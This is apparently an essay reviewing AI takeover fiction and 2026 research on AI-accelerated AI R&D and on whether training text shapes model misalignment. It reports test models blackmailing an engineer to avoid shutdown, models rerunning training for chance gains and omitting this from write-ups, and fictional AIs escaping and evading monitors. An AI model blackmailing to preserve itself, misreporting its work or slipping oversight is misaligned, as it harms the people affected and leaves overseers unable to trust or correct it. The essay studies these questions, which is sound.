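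Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

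METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Lorica also warns that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work. Outsiders can't check the whole case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

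Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In the simple formula, this corresponds to automating about 41% of the work. Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was therefore slightly behind where DeepMind is in August 2024 in Mukobi's story.

nostalgebraist, who had struggled with the opening of the Clippy story, suggested a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments on LessWrong. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace didn't change until late 2025. Nobody gave AI agents the credit for OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not good enough at the time. Anthropic may simply have had the same one-off gain a year later.

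Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers a similar idea, that Anthropic's models took one big step up with Claude Mythos Preview and then kept improving at the old rate. Mowshowitz points out that this fits the public models but not the unreleased ones. The unreleased models could still fit nostalgebraist's version, in which the rate doubled once and then stayed the same. If AI assistance is the cause, the pace should keep rising in 2027 as the assistants improve, but after a one-off gain it should level off.

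### Whether AI can do the research alone

In October, the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a discovery about AI without human help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, cut them off from the internet and asked them to invent a better way to train a model. It compared their results with a recent training method that humans had invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

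On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. This fell to 15% after the testers allowed for how slow its method was and counted only the improvements that were within the rules. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5's write-up includes only a passing mention of this, and Sol's includes none. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human method, did best but still fell short of that method's gain, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

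These results are compatible with METR's because METR measured what people and AI achieve together, not what AI achieves alone, as Epoch AI did. AI can double the pace by taking over much of the engineering while people choose the ideas and check the results. A hundredfold speed-up would leave people only 1% of the work, and rechecking every result an AI reported would take much more than that.

Neither study can show whether a jump within days is possible. METR compared average rates over many months, so a jump in a single night would appear as one or two odd points on a graph. Epoch AI tested two models on one problem, with about a thousandth of the GPU time that Sable gets for its overnight test, and both models already have successors.

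### The forecasters

METR's result persuaded many forecasters to expect faster progress. Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on its AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of this before 2029. Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

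In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reports being much more confident, after METR's result, that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. For progress to keep accelerating, better AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to yield more research even if compute stays fixed, and the research has to produce still better AI. The doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that a compute shortage would prevent any large gain, but Davidson still finds it plausible that the shortage will start to matter later.

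Even the fastest of these forecasts is measured in months, whereas Clippy needs a week. A week would be possible if getting from roughly human to far superhuman AI took very little work. *Foom & Doom 1* puts that work at 0 to 30 person-years and contrasts this with the millions in *AI 2027*. Suppose a company has AIs that can do the work of 100,000 researchers, and that the work divides perfectly among them. They would finish 30 person-years of work in under three hours, but three million would take them 30 years.

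The history of Go gives some support to both sides. One critic of *Foom & Doom 1* noted that a version of DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to better than the best in roughly 25 hours of training. Watching that program alone would have given people about a day's warning. But earlier Go programs had taken many years to work through the human range, so people following the whole field would have had plenty of warning.

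### Whether a slow takeover is less final

A slow takeover can be as final as a fast one. In Christiano's story and in *A Friendly Face*, people have a year or more to act, but during that time they become too dependent on the machines to resist them.

A slow takeover leaves time for accidents, leaks and second opinions. METR's assessment alone took more than twice as long as Clippy's whole campaign. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of progress. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Such a rule is useful only if people have time to measure the acceleration and respond.

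Suppose people have a 5% chance each month of discovering a hostile AI and stopping it. If that monthly chance stays constant, their total chance rises from 5% for a takeover that lasts one month to 84% for one that lasts three years. If it halves every month because they depend on the AI more and more, their total chance stays below about 10% however long the takeover lasts.

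## Whether AI models learn from takeover stories

Clippy is the only AI in these stories that turns against people because of something it has read. In 2022, some of Gwern's readers wondered whether the story could have that effect on a real model. One reader asked Gwern to keep web crawlers off the page, and also asked about getting the Internet Archive to delete its copies. This reader thought HQU's change into Clippy very implausible, but was still a little nervous that search engines could find the story. Yitz suggested spamming the internet with plausible stories about friendly AIs, so that a new AI would recognise itself in one of those instead.

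Another reader replied that recognition would not be enough, because HQU becomes Clippy for the enormous reward it expects from Clippy's plan, and a friendly AI's complicated goals would offer it nothing comparable. Yitz then proposed a friendly story with an even larger reward, and called this a Pascal's mugging, after a version of Pascal's wager in which a stranger gets your wallet by promising a big enough prize. Algon doubted it would work, because the AI would think the promise unlikely to come true. If the AI also cared less about more distant rewards, the total reward a story could offer would be limited.

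Iceman, who wrote *Friendship is Optimal*, posted a long comment that seems written to end up in a future model's training data. In it, Iceman insists that an AI in training is more likely to be Celest-A.I. than a paperclip maker, and gives the AI web addresses for the novel and the cartoon. A reader congratulated Iceman on saving humankind.

### Playing a part and maximising reward

A language model first learns to continue text, in a stage called *pretraining*. To predict what the characters in that text will say, it has to learn how they behave, and some of them are AIs. Later training, called *post-training*, uses methods such as RLHF to turn the model into a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) argues that this assistant is still something like a character in a story the model is writing. If so, the model may fill gaps in the character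 with what it has read about other AIs.

Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another test, someone wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, ending with "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal, which is common in takeover fiction. The test shows that the model has learned the role of an AI with a secret goal and can play it. It is much weaker evidence that the model has such a goal when nobody has told it so.

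Gwern's story includes this mechanism: HQU is "an exquisite roleplayer" and considers what Clippy would do. But HQU acts on the idea because of the expected reward. A model that only imitated characters, and assigned a 0.001% probability to being Clippy, would act like Clippy about once in 100,000 times. HQU multiplies that probability by an enormous reward, so it chooses the Clippy plan every time.

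Most of the readers' objections concern the reward. jbash argued that HQU could give itself an infinite score. A reader called acgt added that if every plan has some chance of leading to an infinite reward, every plan has the same infinite expected value, so HQU has no reason to prefer conquest to doing nothing.

Someone else asked how HQU could compare Clippy's rewards with its own. Two systems with unrelated goals have no common scale, so one might give a million points to an outcome that the other scores as one. Algon's reading of the story avoids this problem because HQU borrows only Clippy's plan and scores it with its own reward estimator. But Algon also thought that HQU could quickly learn a lot about its real reward and conclude that it was just a text predictor.

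None of this applies to a model that is only role-playing, because it doesn't compare rewards. The reader who answered Yitz was therefore right about HQU, but Yitz's friendly stories might still work on a language model.

### Experiments with text about AI

In March 2025 Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, published *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. Turner suggested that predicting text about AIs with bad goals could make a model more likely to adopt them, and called for experiments. A commenter offered Gwern's story as an illustration.

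In the Transformer article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner said the effect was still "pretty hypothetical". Turner had noticed that misbehaviour in real models closely matched what people had predicted online. Those people might have been right, researchers might be finding only what they were looking for, or the predictions might have caused the behaviour.

*Against misalignment as self-fulfilling*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes an early Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained Claude on one of two sets of fake documents. In one set, Claude never engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, while in the other it did so constantly. The version trained on the second set cheated more.

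Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers removed most text about AI from one model's training text. For two others, they added artificial documents that made up about 1% of the training text. One model's documents were about AIs behaving badly, and the other's were about AIs behaving well.

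They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI itself. The added documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before post-training.

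| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect. The bad ones had a small effect on the scenarios they described and none on the others. A model that chose at random would pick the bad option half the time, so 51% may reflect random choice more than a preference for the bad option.

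The experiment has other limits. Choosing between two written options is much easier than carrying out a plan, and the models were far weaker than the best commercial ones. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training to see how much the results varied by chance. The filter removed news and research as well as fiction, so the drop from 45% to 31% doesn't show the effect of fiction alone.

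Tice and colleagues tested friendly fiction separately, with disappointing results. One collection had 5,219 out-of-copyright stories with a kind AI added, including a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. It worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers suggest that fiction contains too much plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply the example of Huck's companion to a question about resisting shutdown.

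### Blackmail and science fiction

Anthropic had better results with fiction. In one of its tests, a model learns from a company's emails that a man is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs of such tests, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

A longer account by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, attributes the blackmail mainly to pretraining. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not teach the model how to behave when it could act on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think the model read the emails as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do, probably because of science fiction. In a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4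 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

The researchers then had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced bad behaviour. A larger collection, which also included non-fiction documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced the rates of blackmail and other bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in an awkward conversation.

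This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that stories caused the bad behaviour. The model might have learned blackmail from fiction about humans, and enough good examples could outweigh that influence too. A direct test would remove science fiction from Claude's pretraining data and leave everything else the same. Anthropic was more confident in public. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description fits forum essays and news reports as well as novels.

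Kutasov and colleagues found a more efficient method than training on fiction. They reduced the average rate on three such tests to about 1% with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises people on their own ethical dilemmas.

### Whether later training removes the effect

AI Futures Project argues that post-training matters much more than the pretraining text. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant its makers wanted rather than like the Terminator. In the experiment with the fake documents, even simple post-training removed most of the extra cheating. The group expects pretraining to matter less as companies spend more on training models to succeed at difficult tasks. It considers that training a likelier source of dangerous goals.

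Tice and colleagues found mixed results. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added good examples. But the model trained with extra text about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary-text model, possibly because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has had plenty of it in its training data. When the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, however, the harm lasted.

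The team's forum post on *Alignment Pretraining* adds that further training on harmless material partly undid the post-training, moving the models back towards their earlier behaviour. However, the team's post-training was simpler than what the large companies use. At Anthropic, models trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's article suggested that a model falls back on characters from pretraining when it meets a situation that post-training did not cover. This would explain why Claude 4 was polite in conversation and still blackmailed Kyle. This possibility is also the most worrying one for takeover, because developers can't train a model in situations where it could really take over the world. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related problem. Most examples of real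 chatbots show good behavior, but discussions of superintelligence are mostly about misalignment, so a model that came to see itself as a superintelligence would have worse examples to follow.

### A few stories among trillions of words

If the seven main stories averaged 10,000 words, which is longer than most of them are, they would total roughly 100,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens on bad AIs, 55,000 times as much, and the rate of bad choices rose by at most six percentage points. If the effect were proportional to the amount of text, the seven stories would raise the rate by about 0.0001 percentage points. The largest companies train their models on far more text, which would dilute the stories further.

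The effect may not be proportional to the amount of text. Tice and colleagues found that adding a tenth as much good text late in training worked about as well as adding it throughout, but they leave open whether a fixed amount would be enough for a much larger model. A story also spreads through copies, summaries and arguments about it. But Claude's paperclips can't be traced to Gwern, because the thought experiment was already well known when Gwern used it.

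Text about a particular model may influence that model more than its length suggests. According to Transformer, Anthropic found that Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had read published transcripts from Anthropic's research on deception. Anthropic needed extra measures to stop this. Those transcripts were about Claude, whereas MoogleBook and Galvanic are fictional. The AI Futures Project says a future AI might identify with the one in *AI 2027* if the scenario proved eerily accurate, though it doesn't expect that much accuracy.

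### Publish, exclude or write another ending

The argument for publishing takeover stories is that one more makes almost no difference to a model but may get people to think. In a comment on Turner's post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked for a disclaimer saying that people should intervene on the AIs, not on human discussion. Turner first called this too defensive but then added a disclaimer.

Another commenter argued that the genre would have been a mistake only if text about misaligned AI were the only human text dangerous to train on, and that even then, *2001: A Space Odyssey* had already spoiled the data. The commenter added that if ordinary text is dangerous for other reasons, people need to discuss misalignment to find that out. This is a persuasive defense of the genre as a whole, but it doesn't show that an author should leave a new story open to crawlers.

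In principle, a story can stay available to people but be excluded from training data. Site owners can post a notice asking crawlers to stay away, or limit how fast crawlers download pages, but neither method is foolproof. Companies can also filter the text themselves, though a real list of banned terms could have gaps, as the fictional company MoogleBook's does. Transformer describes an alternative in which companies label stories about AI as good or bad, so that a model can learn to recognise bad ones that nobody has labelled.

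The main argument against exclusion is that a model may need to know about bad behaviour to avoid it. In the comments on *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers wrote that they did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a critical forum post, weakly favours removing psychotic villains such as Skynet, the enemy in the *Terminator* films, but would keep LessWrong's arguments about why an AI might seek power. Takeover stories are hard to sort this way because they often contain both. The case for removing details of security measures is clearer. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that a model that had not seen these details would have to work out how to get past the measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people could catch.

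In 2022, Yitz suggested writing stories with other endings, and this approach has the best experimental support. A project exploring an "AI fiction publishing house" for such stories has received a $5,000 grant. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* predicts that many of these stories will be naive, because a realistic good future with AI is hard to imagine.

In many of the most effective documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment, an AI considers deceiving people or seizing power and decides against it. An author could therefore keep most of the plot of a takeover story, including the AI's opportunity to win, and change what the AI does with it. A few such stories would still be a tiny part of the training data unless a company gave them more weight. Companies can also produce thousands of their own, as Anthropic did.

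## How far fiction stood in for argument

People on the forums have used takeover stories to support the claim that an AI takeover is possible, to find gaps in their own thinking, to estimate how likely a takeover is, and to persuade others. A story can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

### Answering "it could never happen"

When Yitz proposed friendly stories as a defence against Clippy, David Manheim replied under Gwern's post that this was reasoning from fictional evidence. Manheim said the story was meant to show that almost every objection people had raised to the idea of AI becoming unsafe fails, not to be likely. Yitz answered that the proposal only assumed the story's premises, and that real events might go quite differently.

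Manheim is right about one kind of objection. The claim that no program without a body could ever defeat humanity covers all programs, so a single counterexample refutes it, however improbable. But the counterexample has to be possible in the real world, and fiction can describe impossible things, such as a mathematician squaring the circle. Gwern writes that the network packs decades of training into days, which doesn't show that a real network could.

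Most objections are about what would probably happen, and one story can't refute those. Readers can accept that MoogleBook missed an escape and still expect laboratories to notice escapes. They can also accept that LevAIthan was too slow to protect people from a dangerous AI system and still think that other safe systems would be faster.

A later LessWrong debate made better use of the story. It was about whether the human brain is already close to the limits of efficient computing, which would make a sudden leap past human intelligence harder. One participant thought the Clippy story unrealistic in several ways but asked an opponent whether it broke any of these limits, and how Gwern would have to change it to stay within them. The opponent replied that it broke them at the start. HQU becomes superintelligent with less than 5 × 10²⁴ calculations, about as many as GPT-4's training took, in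 a world that doesn't seem to have even human-level AI. The opponent estimated that human-level AI alone would need about that many.

The figure fits the story, in which HQU stays under the reporting limit of 50,000 petaflop-days, or about 4.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Both participants used Clippy as a worked example, not as evidence, to find out what a general argument about efficiency would rule out. Whether the argument rules out HQU depends on the estimate for the brain, which the story can't help to settle.

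### What the writers learned

simeon_c's advice about protecting the weights came from writing about Magma's model. Before doing so, simeon_c had not clearly seen how much a takeover depends on copying them, or how the copies could exploit the rivalry between the United States and China. An essay can say that an AI "escapes" and move on. To write the scene, simeon_c had to decide why Magma couldn't simply switch the model off.

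The insight about weights doesn't depend on the plot, so readers could test it separately. One reader did so by suggesting that an agent might not need its own weights.

Mukobi expected most of the guesses in the ALICE story to be wrong, but a story can be useful even if they are. Mukobi also agreed with a reader that people should be wary of anchoring on compelling stories. The person who curated the story on LessWrong thought that working through a worldview in detail might sharpen predictions more than making isolated forecasts does. Readers who found the plot implausible could still learn something by working out why.

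Readers could also learn the wrong thing. One of Mukobi's readers suggested that nuclear explosions in space, which would destroy most of the world's electronics, might be one of the few workable responses to an escaped AI. Governments could prepare for this by keeping critical computers and power grids unprotected against such an attack. That would leave every country more exposed to its ordinary enemies at all times, but would help in only one kind of emergency. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely that emergency is, which Mukobi's story does not estimate.

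### Why a story is a poor guide to likelihood

Yudkowsky argued against treating fiction as evidence in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), before he wrote *That Alien Message* and, with Soares, the story of Sable. He wrote that more than half the time, when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first thing people mentioned was *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They didn't think the films were prophecies, but they reasoned as though the events had happened on another planet and might happen again on Earth.

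Yudkowsky had made the same mistake. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a connection and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional person.

His main argument is that an author can't write down a probability distribution. He illustrates this with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% probability and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45% probability. A readable story has to choose one weapon. Gwern likewise has to decide whether Clippy finds a flaw in Linux on Sunday.

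Yudkowsky also describes the problem in terms of bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If a detailed future is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible futures, 98 bits of evidence would narrow them down to four. Nearly all the work is in narrowing the possibilities to those four, and people skip it when they begin by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix*, or whether it will be like Clippy.

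Yudkowsky thought the worst effect of borrowed fiction was that it stops people from using their own imaginations. This danger applies mainly to readers, since simeon_c and Mukobi both wrote their stories to exercise their imaginations. Years later, a LessWrong reader made Yudkowsky's criticism of fiction about one of his own fictional dialogues, which he had asked people to treat as nonfiction in a fictional frame. The reader thought the plot made Yudkowsky's refutations look stronger than they were.

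### Experiments on detail and imagination

The more conditions a prediction contains, the less likely it is to come true. An earthquake that causes a flood can't be more probable than a flood from any cause. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow this rule when estimating probabilities. In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian students about events that might happen in 1983. In July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some people in each group judged an outcome alone, and others judged the same outcome together with a possible cause.

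| Outcome in 1983 | Who judged it | Added cause | Average estimate, outcome alone | Average estimate, with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood drowns more than 1,000 people in North America | Students | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

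All three differences are in the wrong direction, and adding the invasion more than tripled the forecasters' estimate. Many of these people had used scenarios in their work.

Stating a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman gave 171 students a description of a businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50% did. Gwern's long explanation of why HQU wants to be Clippy might have the same effect on readers.

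A reader who had never thought of any way for an AI to take over may reasonably consider a takeover more likely after finding one. But they would be wrong to think a takeover by Clippy's route is more likely than a takeover in general. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in another essay, *Conjunction Fallacy*, which he ends by asking readers how many details their favorite futurist adds to each prediction.

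Later experiments suggest that the error is real but depends on the material. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated an experiment that Kahneman helped run in 2001, giving 1,032 people descriptions of two characters. Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. One group guessed on average that 10 in 100 people like her were bank tellers, while another guessed that 19 were both bank tellers and feminists. James is a college dropout from a bohemian family. People guessed on average that 18 in 100 people like him were Republicans and 15 were both Republicans and artists, so the error did not appear.

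*Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) found that adults made fewer probability errors about people's characters when they had to think aloud. Thinking aloud didn't help them with problems about poker chips. The first result is mildly encouraging for a forum, where readers critique stories in public, but neither experiment dealt with forecasts.

The evidence about imagination is weaker. In Carroll (1978), *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Another 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season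 game, but the two groups did not differ in the record they predicted for the team. Students who also had to explain the event gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it.

Two later experiments found no effect on a related measure, perceived risk, which combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. *A Terrible Future* (Bø and Wolff, 2019) compared three groups, totaling 277 people. One group vividly imagined sitting in a restaurant abroad and hearing explosions and gunfire, another thought about terrorism in general terms, and a control group did neither. The three groups gave similar ratings of the risk of terrorist attacks abroad.

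Terrorism might already have been too vivid for the exercise to add anything. Bø and Wolff (2020) therefore tried floods and extreme temperatures in *I Can See Clearly Now*, and again found no effect. In their pilot survey, people who found a climate event easier to imagine also thought it more probable (a correlation of 0.44), but this could be because people find it easier to imagine what they already expect.

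The evidence therefore gives readers more reason to distrust their reaction to a takeover story's extra causes and motives than to its vividness. None of these experiments used a story of several thousand words, so the size of the effect on Gwern's or Clymer's readers is unknown.

### Ten steps and twenty routes

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome was feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities. They also found that people who judge by scenarios consider a plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps more probable than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. A reader may thus overrate Clippy's plan and underrate the chance that some AI succeeds by another plan.

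Some invented numbers show how large both errors could be. Suppose a takeover needs ten steps, and each has a 70% chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded:

- One route: 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8%

A reader who found every step of such a story fairly convincing should still expect it to fail 97 times in 100. Now suppose there are twenty different routes like this, all independent of one another. The chance that at least one works is:

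- Twenty independent routes: 1 − (1 − 0.028)²⁰ = 44%

This is the best reply to anyone who dismisses takeover because each particular story is far-fetched. But the routes are unlikely to be independent. Every one of them may need an AI that is clever enough, for example. If all twenty share three of their ten steps, those three have to succeed once for everybody, and only the other seven differ:

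- Three shared steps: 0.7³ × [1 − (1 − 0.7⁷)²⁰] = 28%

More routes can't raise this figure above 34%, which is the chance that all three shared steps succeed. The shared steps also matter far more than the others:

| Chance of each shared step | Chance of each other step | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 28% |
| 70% | 90% | 34% |
| 90% | 70% | 60% |
| 50% | 70% | 10% |

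Raising the probability of each of the seven separate steps from 70% to 90% adds six percentage points to the overall probability of a takeover. The same change to the three shared steps adds 32 points. People who disagree about the likelihood of a takeover should therefore spend most of their time on the steps the stories share.

Multiplying the chances of each step can favor sceptics, because anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a middling chance. The steps may also depend on something hidden, such as the AI's ability. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be brilliant, passing each step 95% of the time, or mediocre, passing each 45% of the time. Averaged over the two cases, the chance of passing any single step is still 70%, but the chance of completing all ten is about 30%, compared with 2.8% if the steps were independent. Nearly all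 of that 30% comes from the brilliant AI, so ability is also a shared step, and the most important one.

### Argued, cited or only narrated

The stories of Clippy, Magma's model, U3 and Sable share four steps. The AI becomes capable enough to take control, it acquires a reason to do so, people fail to stop it in time, and it can eventually manage without them. In the table, *argued* means the writer gives a reason that would also apply outside the story, *cited* means the writer points to real research or events, and *narrated* means the step simply happens. Clymer's entries are based only on the published abstract, which summarises the plot, so they can't show how much argument the full story contains.

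| Shared step | Clippy | Magma's model | U3 | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough ability | Sudden jumps cited, their size narrated | Narrated, with one speculative argument | Narrated | Narrated |
| A reason to take control | Argued, from a narrated premise | Argued | Narrated | Argued earlier in the book |
| People fail to stop it | Partly argued, partly luck | Narrated, then argued in the comments | Briefly argued | Partly argued |
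| It can manage without people | Narrated | Narrated | Narrated | Partly argued |

The writers argue best about the AIs' motives. simeon_c argues that rewarding a model for profit can teach it to steal, which would apply to any company that trained a model this way. Gwern's calculation about tiny probabilities and huge rewards is also an argument, but it works only because the plot gives HQU its reward estimator. Sable's motive illustrates an argument from the book's earlier chapters.

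The stories argue least well for the AI's gain in ability, which the arithmetic suggests is the step that matters most. Gwern links to real examples of networks that improve suddenly, but none of them went from a routine experiment to world conquest. simeon_c names existing training methods and suggests, in a footnote marked as speculative, that tree search might teach a language model to do in one step what normally takes a long chain of reasoning. Sable's overnight leap also has little argument behind it, as Collier complained.

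The stories give more support for people's failure to respond. Gwern gives a general reason why LevAIthan is slow, but it is pure luck that nobody is watching the logs when HQU makes its leap. simeon_c defended Magma's carelessness only after a reader attacked it. In the abstract, Clymer blames competition between companies and countries, a reason that applies equally well outside the story. Sable's monitors fail because it thinks in a form they can't interpret, and a real company could choose that design.

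Only Yudkowsky and Soares give much of a reason why an AI could manage without people. In their story, Sable's plague makes people accept automation, but the narrator asserts, without explaining how, that the robots become good enough to run a chip factory. In the other three stories, the machines take over the physical work because the plot requires it.

Many of Gwern's links support details specific to Clippy's route to takeover, such as the cryptocurrency theft. One admirer complained that critics disputed the story's examples and ignored its central claims. That is a fair complaint about the dispute over floating-point numbers, but not about nostalgebraist's and PoignardAzur's questions about HQU's design and Clippy's power supply, which concerned steps that every route needs.

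Evidence from 2026 on hacking and the pace of AI research has since made some steps in these stories easier to believe. That support comes from the experiments, and the steps were still guesses when the stories were written.

### The stories nobody tells

Even twenty well-argued stories would be a poor sample of possible futures, because a writer who works through a plan and finds that the AI would lose has no takeover story to publish. Forum readers therefore see the plots that succeed and don't know how many failed. Some finished scenarios may also go unpublished. simeon_c had written other scenarios but was unsure about publishing them, because readers seemed to get most of the benefit from the first one they read.

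L Rudolf L, who wrote "A Disneyland Without Children" (2023), noticed that LessWrong had surprisingly few concrete stories of realistic AI catastrophe for a community so fond of fiction. The exceptions, such as Gwern's and Mukobi's, were about fast takeoff and direct takeover, even though slower disasters made up a large part of many people's estimates of the danger. L Rudolf L thought slower disasters were less common in fiction because they were less cinematic. It is hard to make a gripping scene out of many companies and governments each following local incentives until nobody is in control.

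"A Disneyland Without Children", which takes its title from a phrase of Bostrom's, describes a technological and economic wonderland that gradually becomes a grey, dead world of limitless but useless plenty, without any treacherous turn. The underlying problem is *goodharting*, a forum term named after the economist Charles Goodhart. When people pursue a measure of success hard enough, it stops measuring what they cared about. In this story, the economy keeps producing more even when that no longer does anyone any good.

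L Rudolf L's readers questioned the economics, arguing that the present economy depends on people at almost every point, which might limit how far it could go wrong without them. L Rudolf L welcomed the question, considered it neglected and tried to answer it in the comments. Readers had found in this story a kind of gap that Clippy's readers had little reason to look for, since Clippy destroys the economy within a month.

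The bias towards speed is weaker if we include *A Friendly Face*, U3 and Sable, which all unfold over more than a year. The bias towards a scheming AI is stronger, since a single AI system, often running as many copies, pursues its own goal in six of the seven main stories, and rival agents do so in *Agentic Mess*. Christiano's 2021 story is closer to the kind of disaster L Rudolf L describes, but it too ends with machines seizing control by force.

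People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. In *The Availability Heuristic*, Kitzmann and Mistele describe an experiment in which people heard a list of 39 names. One version had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and another reversed the sexes. Of 99 people, 80 wrongly thought the list had more names of the sex with the famous names. Someone who remembers Clippy, ALICE and Sable but can't name one AI from a slow economic disaster could easily make a similar mistake about which kind of future is more likely.

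### Changing other people's minds

One of Mukobi's readers thought stories were a promising way to make people, especially AI researchers, understand the danger on a gut level. Another thought the ALICE story was far better than the paperclip analogy and wanted a sequel. A story may well help someone who accepts an argument but has never felt that it was about the real world. The story becomes a problem when the feeling it produces raises their estimate of the danger and they mistake that feeling for a reason.

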